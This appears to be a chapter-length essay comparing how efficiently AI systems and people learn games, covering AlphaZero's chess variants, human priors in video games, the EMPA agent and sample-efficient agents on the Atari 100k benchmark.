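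AlphaZero's chess training took about nine hours and 44 million games of self-play. A person who played ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's first-generation AI chips, called TPUs, to generate the games and 16 second-generation TPUs (64 in the 2017 preprint) to train the network. According to DeepMind (2018), AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then a champion chess program, after four hours of training.

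The fully trained AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, winning 155 and losing 6. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. Its network had therefore learned a good deal about which moves are worth examining, which is a more interesting achievement than Deep Blue's speed. But the chess network played only chess, and DeepMind trained separate networks for shogi and Go.

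### Nine new versions of chess

Two years later, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) used the same method in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* to find out how chess would change under nine alternative rules. They were interested in game design. Top players memorize long opening sequences and draw many of their games. A small rule change might make the game livelier, but people could take decades to develop a new variant.

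The researchers trained ten networks from scratch, one for each of nine variants and one for ordinary chess. Each network trained for a million steps of 4,096 positions, compared with 700,000 steps for the original AlphaZero chess network. Together, the ten networks trained for about fourteen times as many steps as the original. Each then played 10,000 games against itself at one second per move and 1,000 at one minute per move.

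To estimate what the pieces are worth, the researchers fitted a simple formula that predicts the winner of the fast games from the difference in the number of each piece. The table gives the estimated values in pawns.

| Version | Rule change | Knight | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | None | 3.05 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
| No-castling | No castling at all | 2.97 | 5.02 | 9.49 |
| No-castling (10) | No castling in the first ten moves | 3.14 | 5.37 | 9.85 |
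| Pawn one square | Pawns never move two squares | 2.95 | 5.36 | 9.62 |
| Stalemate=win | Stalemate counts as a win, not a draw | 2.95 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| Self-capture | Players may capture their own pieces | 3.10 | 5.34 | 9.42 |
| Pawn-back | Pawns may step back one square | 2.65 | 4.67 | 9.39 |
| Semi-torpedo | Pawns may also move two squares from the third row | 2.72 | 4.69 | 8.30 |
| Torpedo | Pawns may move two squares from anywhere | 2.25 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
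| Pawn-sideways | Pawns may step sideways | 1.80 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

The values for ordinary chess are close to those in chess books, which suggests that the method works. Measured in pawns, the other pieces are worth less when pawns become more mobile, because each pawn is worth more. In Pawn-sideways, AlphaZero often gives up a knight for two pawns, which would usually be a bad trade in ordinary chess.

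Torpedo, Semi-torpedo, No-castling and Stalemate=win had fewer draws than ordinary chess, though the differences could be small. *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero* (2022), the journal version of the study, reports that counting stalemate as a win reduced draws by 2.4% at one second per move and 0.8% at one minute. Draws became more common in every version when AlphaZero had more time per move, so perfect play may lead to a draw in all of them.

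Torpedo chess has no champions, so the researchers couldn't measure how strong the new networks were. They assumed that such small rule changes would leave AlphaZero about as strong as before. To check this, they relied partly on Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author and world champion from 2000 to 2007. He studied the games and assessed each variant. He found No-castling promising because both kings stay exposed, and Pawn-sideways "incredibly complex", with patterns that can look alien to a chess player. His judgment makes it plausible that the networks played at a very high level, though it can't replace a match.

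Under the efficiency reading, the study gives mixed evidence of intelligence. Chollet attributes intelligence to the training procedure, which showed some generality by learning ten versions of chess without redesign, though the versions are very similar. But the researchers had to repeat the full training for each version, even Stalemate=win, which Kramnik thought had little effect on the opening and middle of the game.

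### How chess players adapt

Kramnik had expected the loss of castling to help White slightly, and in AlphaZero's games it did. At one second per move, White scored 53.3% without castling and 51.8% in ordinary chess. He also thought the main principles of developing pieces and protecting the king would still apply, while most specific opening sequences wouldn't. So he could use what he knew about chess to reason about a game that hardly anyone had played.

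Tomašev and colleagues examined fast games from a no-castling tournament for professionals in Chennai in January 2020. In one, Arjun Kalyan made a natural knight move against D. Gukesh, who later became world champion. According to AlphaZero's analysis, the move was a mistake because it blocked a pawn that could have helped shelter the king. Both players later moved their kings to safety at the wrong time. In another game, Kramnik began with a pawn advance at the side of the board, which is a good idea without castling. The professionals evidently didn't have to relearn chess from scratch, but their old habits sometimes misled them. People also blunder in ordinary fast chess, so we can't tell how many of the mistakes came from the new rule.

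Chess960, also called Fischer Random or Freestyle chess, offers more evidence from human players. It keeps the rules of chess, apart from an adjustment to castling, but shuffles the back row into one of 960 arrangements, so memorized openings are of little use. Colodro (2026) reports in *Quantifying complexity in Chess960* that Marc Barthelemy analysed all 960 starting positions with modern chess engines and found the standard one statistically typical in complexity and first-move advantage. If a player does worse in Chess960, the likely reason is therefore unfamiliarity rather than harder positions.

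Ordinary ratings seem to predict the best players of Chess960, also called freestyle chess, fairly well. Magnus Carlsen, the top-rated player at ordinary chess, won a 2024 event whose field, listed in Chess.com's guide to *freestyle chess*, included eight of the world's top 25 players. He later won all nine games at the Grenke Freestyle Open, six of them against grandmasters from the world's top 50, according to Chess.com's *Magnus Carlsen Hits 2900 As Freestyle Chess Introduces New Ratings*. The economist Mehmet Ismail calculated that Carlsen had played like someone rated 3191. That figure depends on the method, because no finite rating gives an expected score of 100%.

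These events aren't a precise test. Players in invitational fields have similar ratings, so their finishing order is hard to predict in any form of chess, and Grenke was one excellent week for one player. Hikaru Nakamura, another leading player at ordinary chess, won the 2022 Fischer Random championship, which fits the pattern but adds little precision. A larger problem is that ratings only compare players with one another. If shuffling the pieces made everybody play 20% worse, Carlsen would still win. To measure how well people adapt, researchers would need to compare the quality of their moves in ordinary chess and Fischer Random.

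Memory experiments give a reason to expect some loss. In 1973 the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon showed a master, a good amateur and a beginner chess positions for five seconds and asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. With positions from real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur 8 and the beginner 4. With randomly placed pieces, the master's advantage disappeared. The usual explanation is that masters remember familiar groups of pieces, called chunks, instead of single pieces.

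That study had only three participants, and later work qualified its result. In 1996 Fernand Gobet and Simon reviewed experiments with random positions and found that strong players generally keep a small advantage. They also found that people remember mirror images of normal positions less well, which suggests that a chunk is tied to particular squares. In this respect human chess memory is more specific than AlphaZero's convolutional network, which can recognize a local pattern wherever it occurs.

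A large part of a chess master's skill consists of patterns from one game, learned over many years. In this respect, people differ less from AlphaZero than we might expect if we measure intelligence by how efficiently someone learns. Their advantage is that they can still use the rest of what they know when some of those patterns stop being useful.

### Could AlphaZero have kept its old network?

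Tomašev and colleagues trained from scratch for each variant because they wanted to compare the variants. A network that had already learned ordinary chess might have been biased toward moves that work in ordinary chess. Training every network the same way made it more likely that any differences they found came from the rules.

The software didn't require training a new network for each variant. AlphaZero's output covers 4,672 possible chess moves, and the program rules out the illegal ones in each position. These moves already include a one-square step sideways or backwards from any square where there's room. A network trained on ordinary chess could therefore have played nearly every move in the nine variants, and its training could have continued on each variant.

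One result in the study hints that this would have helped. The researchers took typical openings from the no-castling network and compared the probabilities that it (*p*) and the ordinary network (*q*) give them. The average of log(*p*/*q*) was 13.19 for an opening of 20 half-moves, or 0.66 per half-move. Since *e*<sup>0.66</sup> is about 1.9, the ordinary network typically gives each move about half the probability that the no-castling network does. By a similar rough calculation, choosing at random among legal moves would give less than a sixth. The ordinary network's first guesses are therefore far better than random, although its estimates of who is winning might transfer less well.

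In *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) tested transfer directly with smaller programs that learn the way AlphaZero does. Marcus had pointed out that people can play on a board of a different size without retraining, and that DeepMind's programs couldn't. Soemers and colleagues used a network design that works on any size of board. They trained a network on one game for 20 hours, moved it to another game without further training, and had it play 300 games against a network trained for 20 hours on that second game.

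Networks trained on a small board often played well on a larger one. A network trained on Minishogi, a small version of shogi, won 97% of its games of full shogi against the network trained on full shogi. Games on small boards are quicker, so the Minishogi network got through more games in its 20 hours of training, which makes the result less surprising. Still, the result shows that practice at one game can replace practice at another, and can even be a better use of limited training time.

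When the board's shape or the way to win changed, however, the transferred network usually won almost no games. The same was true for most pairs of different games. One changed goal came from Misère Hex, where a player loses by making the connection that wins ordinary Hex. A person told this rule knows at once to avoid the old goal. The search also uses the new rule, but the network's evaluations still come from training on the old goal.

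Soemers and colleagues then trained each transferred network on the new game for another 20 hours. Many ended up about equal to a network trained only on that game, and many others were better, particularly in games about making lines of pieces. Some were much worse. Networks that had first learned Diagonal Hex, where only diagonal connections count, often lost badly at ordinary Hex even after the extra training. Their earlier training still handicapped them, as ordinary chess habits sometimes handicapped the players in Chennai.

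Networks like AlphaZero's can transfer some of what they learn to a new game, but unreliably, and mostly when the new game resembles the old one in the right way. Nobody seems to have run the most useful experiment for the nine chess variants, which would be to continue training the ordinary chess network on No-castling and count the games it needs to match the network trained specifically for that variant.

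### Games, hours and energy

Whether AlphaZero or a person learns chess more efficiently depends on what we count. We assume that a strong human player has studied for 10,000 hours and played 50,000 games. DeepMind's papers don't report energy use, so we also assume that each chip, with its share of the server, draws 100 watts, and that a human brain draws 20. The human and energy figures below are therefore only illustrative.

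| Cost of learning chess | AlphaZero | Person | Cheaper learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 44 million | 50,000 | Person, by about 900 times |
| Hours on the clock | 9 | 10,000 | AlphaZero, by about 1,100 times |
| Hours of chip or brain use | 45,000 | 10,000 | Person, by 4.5 times |
| Energy (kilowatt-hours) | 4,500 | 200 | Person, by about 20 times |

Of these measures, the number of games is closest to what Chollet means by experience, and it favours people by a wide margin. The comparison somewhat understates AlphaZero's efficiency, because it finished far stronger than any person. It overtook Stockfish, which was already well above human level, less than halfway through its training steps. But even the 19 million or so games it would have played by then are nearly 400 times the human figure. People also learn from books and teachers, so counting only their games leaves out much of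 their chess experience.

A program can also learn from human games. *Learning to play the Chess Variant Crazyhouse above World Champion Level* (Czech, Willig and colleagues, 2019) describes CrazyAra, a network trained on 569,537 human games of Crazyhouse, in which players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own. The training took a day and a half, and CrazyAra then beat the 2017 world champion by four games to one. AlphaZero played about 77 times as many games to learn chess. The two programs learned different games and reached different levels, so the ratio doesn't measure efficiency, but good examples clearly reduce the practice a network needs.

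Someone who just wants a strong player soon has good reason to prefer AlphaZero. It is ready the same day, and its owners can copy the trained network as often as they like, whereas every human beginner has to learn chess from scratch. This advantage shrinks if the rules keep changing, because DeepMind's approach requires another full training run for each new rule, while Kramnik could play sensible no-castling chess as soon as he heard the rule.

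## What people already know when they meet a new video game

Like Kramnik with no-castling chess, people who try an unfamiliar video game already know things that help them play it, such as that keys open doors and that spikes hurt. This knowledge, rather than a better way of learning, may explain much of why people need less practice than programs.

### How fast people learn

In Frostbite, an Atari game from 1983, the player builds an igloo by jumping between drifting ice floes while avoiding bears, snow geese and the water. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) compares DeepMind's professional tester, who practised for about two hours, with DQN, which practised for almost 500 times as long. DQN reached less than 10% of the tester's level. Improved versions reached 83% and 96%, but they also learned slowly. After two hours of play, the 83%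 version was still below 3.5%, compared with about 1.5% for random play.

Two of the paper's authors also tried the game. Each watched about two minutes of expert play on YouTube and practised for 15 to 20 minutes. Their best sessions scored 7,810 and 6,710 points, while the tester averaged 4,335. This informal trial compares two people's best sessions with the tester's average over 30 sessions.

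Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017) collected more systematic data for *Human Learning in Atari*. They gave each of 127 people, recruited online, one of four Atari games that they hadn't played before. Players did better than random within the first minute, and in three of the four games they reached the tester's level within 15 minutes. This comparison again favors the players, because the learning curves plot each player's best score so far, while the tester's score is an average. On every game, people took only a few minutes to pass the score that a successor of DQN had reached after 115 hours. The researchers call this comparison unfair, because people arrive with a working visual system and the network has to learn to see.

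Researchers tested what helps beginners at the video game Frostbite. People who played the normal game averaged 356 points on their first attempt. A second group saw the birds, fish and other animals as blurred shapes and averaged 417, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A third group read the original instruction manual first and averaged 1,848. A fourth watched a video of a fairly good player for a minute and a half and averaged 1,144.

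So knowing that a shape was a bird didn't help beginners. A bird in a game might be food or a threat, and the ones in Frostbite push the player around, which real birds of that size couldn't do. But the water, the ice floes and the igloo were still recognizable after the blurring, so players still had some of the most useful clues.

Advice from other players also helps. In *Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills and colleagues, 2025), 120 people played games made of plain coloured squares, some with a message from an earlier player and some without. The messages sped up learning, partly because their readers took fewer risks and made the key discoveries sooner. Counting only a person's hours of play therefore misses some of the relevant experience. Anyone who reads a manual benefits from someone else's practice, and DQN had no way to use one.

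### Removing the clues

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tried to measure how much prior knowledge helps players by changing a game so that they couldn't use it. In the original version, a robot climbs past hazards to reach a princess. Forty people finished it in just under a minute, with about 3,000 inputs. When new textures hid what everything was, another forty people took two minutes and 6,500 inputs. The game gives no reward until the end, so the researchers used a reinforcement-learning program with an added reward for curiosity. It needed about 4 million inputs for either version.

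For the main experiment, the researchers built a larger game. The player climbs ladders, fetches a key and takes it to a door, and has to start again after touching an angry pink creature, landing on spikes or falling off the bottom. Players knew only that they should finish quickly using the arrow keys. The researchers made several versions with the same layout and shortest route, and recruited a separate group of 120 people online for each.

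| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders need an odd sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Objects and ladders are plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Objects have misleading pictures | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Empty space is textured and no two platforms or ladders match | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
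| Plain-block objects sit among many decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| Meaning, objects, uses and similarity all hidden | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

In the original game, nearly everyone reached the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of 120 people did. Players did even worse when the pictures were misleading, with the pink creature and the spikes made to look like coins and ice cream, and the key and the door made to look like spikes and enemies.

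With all four kinds of clue hidden, people wandered almost at random. Many gave up, and the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25 to keep them playing. Several said they could finish only by memorizing the game. Because slow players could quit or reach the 30-minute limit, the 20-minute estimate may well be too low.

Two other versions kept the same pictures. One turned the screen on its side, so that things fell sideways, and the other reversed the arrow keys. Players took nearly three minutes on each.

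From these results, Dubey and colleagues rank the kinds of knowledge players have. The idea that distinct objects are worth investigating ranks highest, followed by the expectation that things that look alike behave alike. The meanings of objects and their affordances (what they let you do, such as climb) come third, and knowledge of how to operate a particular object comes last. Infants acquire this knowledge in roughly the same order. They have a basic notion of objects by two months and group things by similarity at three to five months, but they don't recognize individual objects quickly until 18 to 24 months.

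The experiment supports this ranking only weakly, because the versions build on one another. The decoy version also hides what objects mean, and the version with mismatched platforms also hides affordances. The decoys add 3.4 minutes to the time for the version they build on, and the mismatched platforms add 2.9. Hiding only meanings adds 2.5 minutes to the original time, and hiding only affordances adds 2.9. These increases are similar, and the order reverses when they are measured as ratios, since the decoys multiply the playing time by 1.8 and hiding affordances multiplies it by 2.6.

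A busier screen might also be harder to read, whatever the player knows. To check this, Dubey and colleagues ran their program on versions of the small game, because the large one was too hard for it. Hiding meanings, objects or affordances made no significant difference. Hiding similarity nearly doubled the number of inputs the program needed, probably because its convolutional network detects the same patterns everywhere on the screen, which gives it a similarity prior. The check is useful, but visual clutter could still hinder people in ways that don't affect a network.

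Even with the clues hidden, people learned much faster than the program. Players of the small game made about 3,000 inputs a minute, or some 60,000 in 20 minutes, while the program needed 4 million for an easier game. But we can't credit that whole difference to a better learning process either, because the players still knew about gravity and arrow keys, and that games have goals. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the controls, even they could hardly finish the game, although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

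### EMPA, a program with human-like assumptions

If prior knowledge explains most of people's speed, a program with similar knowledge should learn about as fast as they do. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) built such a program, EMPA (Exploring, Modeling and Planning Agent), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*. They compared it with 300 people on 90 simple two-dimensional games, with 20 people playing each game. Every object was a block of one colour, and the colours were shuffled between players so that nobody could recognize a key or a monster by sight.

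EMPA's model of a game is a list of rules in the Video Game Description Language (VGDL), which game designers use to write such games. The rules specify how each kind of object moves, what happens when two kinds touch, and what ends the game. For example, blue blocks might chase the player, green ones might open if the player holds a red one, and the game might end in a win when no white ones remain. EMPA compares possible sets of rules, θ, by how well they explain what it has seen:

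$$p(\theta \mid s, a) \propto p(s \mid \theta, a)\; p(\theta)$$

Here *s* is the sequence of game states so far and *a* is the sequence of actions. The prior *p*(θ) is the same for every set of rules. Suppose the player touches a yellow block and it disappears. This event might have a probability of 0.99 under the rule "the player picks up yellow blocks" and 0.01 under the rule "yellow blocks stop the player". If these were the only candidates, EMPA would assign the first rule a probability of 0.99 after a single touch.

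EMPA can learn a lot from one touch because it assumes that contact between the same two kinds of object always has the same effect, unless something the player carries changes it. This assumption also makes exploring simple. EMPA tries to bring together each pair of kinds that it hasn't yet seen touch, even if it has to plan a long detour.

EMPA plans by simulating possible actions in its most probable model of the game. Most of these games give no reward for a long time, so EMPA adds its own rewards for progress in the simulation. If the goal in that model is to collect all the diamonds, each diamond collected counts as a subgoal, and moving towards the nearest one earns a small extra reward.

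The researchers measured learning efficiency as

$$\kappa = \frac{c}{L} \cdot \frac{c}{n}$$

where *c* is how many levels the player finishes, *L* how many the game has and *n* how many steps the player took. Someone who finishes four of five levels in 800 steps scores 0.8 × 0.005 = 0.004. EMPA did better than people on about two-thirds of the games and was within a factor of ten of them, in one direction or the other, on 79 of the 90. Double DQN, an improved DQN, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In Bait, where the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key, EMPA finished all five levels in under 1,000 steps, about as fast as the median person. Double DQN took 250,000 steps to finish two levels and hadn't finished the others after a million.

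People usually completed these games within 1,000 actions. After that many actions, the deep networks were still trying things at random. Tsividis and colleagues say that those networks were not designed to learn quickly, and that they included them only to show how much human-like assumptions could help.

EMPA has a great deal built in. It receives a list of objects and their positions, whereas Double DQN gets an image. It is told from the start which object it controls and which ones are walls. Its built-in rules are that objects affect each other only by touching, and that a game ends when the number of some kind of object reaches zero. The game also pauses while EMPA computes, for up to 24 hours in total, while people had to play in real time.

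EMPA's most valuable built-in knowledge was its language for describing games, which is a part of VGDL. With ten kinds of object, this language allows more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ different games, but about 125 well-chosen yes-or-no questions would be enough to pick out one of them. An image-based network has to learn that there are objects before it can distinguish between games this precisely. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether their approach would work in environments that fit its assumptions less closely.

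The language alone wasn't enough. When the researchers made EMPA explore at random or removed parts of its planner, it failed on about as many games as Double DQN did. It still had the list of objects and the language for describing rules, but it often couldn't get far enough into a game to learn how to win.

### Does knowing what to use count as intelligence?

EMPA learns about as fast as people within its family of games because its engineers gave it the right assumptions, so it is hard to treat human speed as proof of a superior learning process. EMPA would score poorly on Chollet's formula, because its builders knew the family of games in advance and its priors contain nearly everything a player needs, leaving only a hundred or so bits to learn. But people also arrive with assumptions about objects, contact and goals. The same formula should count those assumptions, whether they come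 from evolution or childhood, and nobody knows how much of the human score would be left.

A newer study supports the same conclusion. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with 32 people who had learned colour-block games in a brain scanner. The researchers measured how far each system's distribution of steps to a first win was from the human distribution, with 0 meaning identical. The closest language model scored 0.28, EMPA 0.49 and Double DQN 3.07. The researchers attribute most of the difference between the language models and the deep networks to the language models' broad prior knowledge. The language models were less similar to people when winning the same level again. People needed a median of 32 steps, while the models' medians ranged from 45 to 88, mostly because the models tended to replay their first winning route, including its detours.

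A defender of human learning can answer that an adult who knows thousands of facts about fire, birds and ice cream still has to decide within seconds which of them matter in a new game. People sometimes decide badly. Dubey and colleagues made a tiny game with a robot, a princess and rewards hidden in the empty space. Thirty people went straight to the princess, which ended the game, and a program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

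The best evidence for this answer comes from the versions in which people's knowledge was wrong. When ladders looked ordinary but took an odd key sequence to climb, players still worked out how to climb them and finished in 3.6 minutes on average. With misleading pictures they took 6.1 minutes, so they had stopped trusting what they saw fairly quickly. Knowing the answer beforehand can't explain this speed, although general experience with deceptive games may have helped.

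People can also use what they have learned to pursue goals they weren't trained for. Lake and colleagues point out that someone who can play Frostbite could also try to get the lowest possible score, or to beat a friend by only a few points to avoid embarrassing them. DQN would need retraining for each of these goals. They didn't test this, but it's hard to doubt for the simpler goals.

It may not be possible to separate knowledge from learning ability. *Action video game play facilitates "learning to learn"* describes an experiment in which people played either action games or other video games for 45 hours. The researchers concluded that action games make people faster at learning new perception and working memory tasks. Only 25 people completed this first study, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If the effect is real, the training changed how people learn as well as what they know.

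Ordinary video games also suit human assumptions unusually well, because people design them for other people. *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (2025) argues that games people find intuitive probably match the biases they bring to learning, and recommends such games for testing whether machines adapt as people do. That is sensible if we want machines that cope with the human world, but such games are a poor way to compare how well people and machines learn from an equal start.

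*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested students and AI agents on 20 text games written with unfamiliar rules, some of them deliberately perverse. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch gets the player promoted and hard work doesn't. Between 21 and 30 students played each game. The peak scores of the best student on each game averaged 84.3, higher than any AI agent's score, but the average over all students was 43.6, which 30 of the 31 agent setups beat. The 84.3 is a flattering figure because it comes from picking the best of about two dozen players afterwards. The low average may partly reflect boredom, since some players stopped testing the rules in later rounds. Unlike some agents, the students also couldn't write code. The study had no version with sensible rules, so we can't tell how much the perverse rules lowered the students' scores. Still, the results don't support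 the idea that people in general keep a large advantage over AI when their expectations no longer hold.

On this evidence, we can infer little about how well people learn from seeing them pick up an ordinary game in minutes, and more from seeing them recover quickly from a wrong assumption. It would be odd to leave the ability to choose well among things one already knows out of intelligence. But if that ability counts for people, it should also count for a machine that brings knowledge from elsewhere and picks out the parts that fit a new game.

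## Atari 100k: agents limited to two hours of play

In most of the comparisons so far, the program had far more practice than the person. The standard Atari 100k test gives an agent about two hours of play in each game, roughly as much as DeepMind's professional tester had. Since 2021 several agents have matched the tester on average, which is the best evidence from Atari that programs can learn efficiently.

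### The two-hour limit

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019) introduced the test. An agent gets 100,000 decisions in each of 26 games. Each decision lasts four frames, so the agent plays each game for 400,000 frames, or about 1.85 hours at 60 frames a second.

The human scores come from the tester in the original DQN study. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* explains that researchers use them as fixed reference values.

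DQN, which had no such limit, used 200 million frames, 500 times as many as Atari 100k allows. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) reports that Agent57 needed 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of continuous play, to pass the human score on all 57 games. The paper's own agent, MEME, did it in 390 million frames, or about 75 days. The paper measures how much practice an agent needs to reach a set level of skill, as Chollet recommends, whereas Atari 100k compares how skilled agents become after a set amount of practice.

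### How agents came to match the tester

Kaiser and colleagues' agent, SimPLe, needed less real play because it learned to simulate the game. Its network took the last four frames and the agent's action, and predicted the next frame and any points. SimPLe played a little of the real game, used what it saw to improve the simulator, and then practised inside the simulator, repeating this cycle 15 times. It made 15.2 million simulated decisions, about 150 for every real one. Errors build up when a simulator works from its own predictions, so each stretch of simulated play started from real frames and usually lasted only 50 decisions.

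SimPLe's median human-normalized score was only 0.14. Other researchers soon did about as well without a simulator by retuning Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. SimPLe and the retuned Rainbow each did better on 13 of the 26 games.

The next agents learned more from each image. Many games award points rarely, so an agent that learns only from points gets little guidance. SPR, the agent in *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* (2020), also learned to predict its own network's internal summary of future screens. It checks these predictions against the screens that follow, so it can learn even when it scores nothing. Researchers call this self-supervised learning. SPR's median score was 0.415.

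In 2021 an agent passed the human reference on both the mean and the median for the first time. This was EfficientZero, which Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, built from MuZero, the successor of AlphaZero that learns its own model of a game and searches through it. MuZero reached a median of only 0.23 in two hours, and Ye and colleagues made three changes to it:

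- They trained the model's predicted summary of the next screen to match the network's summary of the actual next screen, much as in SPR. Without this change, the median fell from 1.09 to 0.34.
- They had the network predict total points over several steps, not the exact step at which each point comes. In Pong, it's easy to see that a motionless paddle will miss the ball, but hard to say in which frame the player will lose the point.
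- They corrected for the age of stored play. The points in an old recording reflect how a weaker version of the agent played, so EfficientZero uses fewer of them and runs a new search to estimate what its current version would score from there.

Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023), in *Bigger, Better, Faster*, then got similar results without any search. Their agent, BBF, kept SPR's self-supervised training but used a much larger network and updated it more often. DQN updates its network once every four decisions, while BBF makes eight updates per decision by reusing stored play. This much training on so little data tends to make a network fit its earliest experiences too closely. BBF therefore resets its network every 40,000 updates, replacing the values in the last layers with random ones and moving those in the earlier layers halfway towards random ones. It keeps the stored play,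 so it can relearn from everything it has seen so far.

| Agent | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean | Games above the tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe (2019) | 0.44 | 0.14 | – | 2 |
| SPR (2020) | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 6 |
| EfficientZero (2021) | 1.94 | 1.09 | 1.02 | 14 |
| BBF (2023) | 2.25 | 0.92 | 1.05 | 12 |
| EfficientZero V2 (2024) | 2.43 | 1.29 | – | – |

SPR's figures in the table come from a later set of 100 runs per game, so they differ slightly from the published ones.

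### The record in 2025 and 2026

The last agent in the table, from *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), has the highest mean and median. It improves on how EfficientZero reuses old play. To judge an old situation, it averages over continuations simulated from there with its current model and search, so it relies less on what an earlier version of the agent did next. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* still named it the record holder in July 2025.

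More recent agents have scored lower. Simulus, from *Uncovering Untapped Potential in Sample-Efficient World Model Agents* (2025), reached an interquartile mean of 0.99 and beat the tester on 13 games. It was the best in the paper's comparison among agents that learn a model of the game but don't search ahead. *JEDI* (Lim, Shah and colleagues, May 2026) reported a mean of 1.45. *NASDAQ* (2026) lists interquartile means from 0.35 to 0.54 for five agents, including the general-purpose DreamerV3. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, November 2026) reported 0.96 for an extension of BBF.

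This doesn't necessarily mean that progress has stopped, because some of these teams weren't trying to break the record. Lim and colleagues deliberately left out agents that search ahead, such as EfficientZero. Feigenbaum and colleagues could run only two updates per decision, compared with BBF's eight, and they expect their agent to do better with more.

Small differences between the top agents mean little. Agarwal and colleagues used Atari 100k as their main example of unreliable statistics. They found that comparing medians reliably takes 50 to 100 runs per game, and that two sets of 100 runs of the same agent could still give medians 20% apart. The median also shifts systematically with the number of runs. For SPR, the shift between 5 and 100 runs was more than a third of SPR's lead over a rival agent.

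Some teams had also changed how they scored their agents. The team behind an agent called CURL reported its best results during training, rather than the usual results at the end. When Agarwal and colleagues scored a retuned version of Rainbow the same way, it scored far higher than CURL, which had looked like the better agent.

EfficientZero's published interquartile mean of 1.02 comes from three runs per game and BBF's 1.05 from 50, so we can't tell from these scores which agent is better. But the rise from SPR's 0.34 to more than 1 is much too large to be due to chance.

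### Computing in place of experience

These agents need less play because they do more computing with each frame. The table shows how much computing it takes to train some of them on a single game. A GPU-hour is one hour on one graphics processor, in most of these cases an Nvidia A100.

| Agent | Training for one game | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| BBF | 10 hours on half a processor | 5 |
| EfficientZero | 8.5 hours on four processors, plus 512 ordinary processor cores | 34 |
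| JEDI | 38 hours on one processor | 38 |
| IRIS | A week on half a processor | 84 |
| DIAMOND | 98 hours on one processor | 98 |

The last three agents practise inside a learned simulator, as SimPLe did. DIAMOND generates each simulated frame with diffusion, a slow technique that many image generators use. JEDI applies diffusion to a compressed version of the screen, a twelfth of the size. Its mean score is almost the same as DIAMOND's (1.45 against 1.46), and it trains in less than half the time.

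An agent may compute for days to learn from less than two hours of play. But more computing doesn't guarantee a better score. BBF uses about a seventh of EfficientZero's GPU-hours and scores about as well.

Feigenbaum and colleagues also show that extra computing can easily go to waste. With two updates per decision, their runs of BBF had an interquartile mean of 0.84. When they made the network about five times as large, the score fell to 0.72 and training took 14 times as long, probably because the larger network overfitted. They then trained five networks of the original size and averaged their estimates, which raised the score to 0.96 but took eight times the GPU-hours. Schwarzer and colleagues got 1.05 from a single network by making eight updates per decision, which takes about four times as much computing as two. Although the scores come from different teams' runs, training more often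 on the same play seems to be a better use of extra computing than enlarging the network or averaging several.

Chollet's formula doesn't count all this extra computing, because replaying a recording or imagining a game gives the agent no new information about the task. This is reasonable if we care about robots or medical treatment, where each trial is slow or risky and extra computing is less of a problem. An agent that takes 98 hours to learn from two hours of play would rate lower under Pei Wang's definition, which requires a system to work with limited resources.

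### How efficient is this learning?

BBF's network starts with random values, so the agent doesn't know that balls bounce or that spikes hurt. It has much more to learn about a game than the tester did. If it reaches the same score after the same amount of play, it must have learned more in that time. The agent gets credit for this under Chollet's formula, because a person's prior knowledge limits how difficult the task can be rated for them. These results show that reinforcement learning doesn't always need hundreds of hours to do what a person does in two.

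The credit may be small, though. The agent is tested on the same game it practised, so the generalization difficulty is low for both sides, and the formula could give both of them scores near zero. Those scores wouldn't be exactly zero, since two hours of play may not reach everything a good player encounters later in a game. The game scores also don't show whether an agent relies on shortcuts that would fail in an altered game.

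People may also need less than two hours of practice, since the players in Tsividis and colleagues' study reached the tester's level within 15 minutes in most games. An agent that reaches that level after two hours may therefore still learn several times more slowly than a person.

#### Games far below human level

BBF beat the tester on only 12 of the 26 games, although its mean score was 2.25, more than twice the human reference. Breakout alone, where it scored 12.8 times the human reference, accounts for over a fifth of its total. It reached 3% of the human level in Seaquest and 14% in Alien. In Private Eye it averaged 40 points, while the tester averaged 69,571.

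The interquartile mean also hides these failures, so Schwarzer and colleagues report the optimality gap as well. It treats any score above 1 as exactly 1, then averages how far the scores fall below 1. BBF's gap was 0.34, so despite its successes in some games, it fell far short in others.

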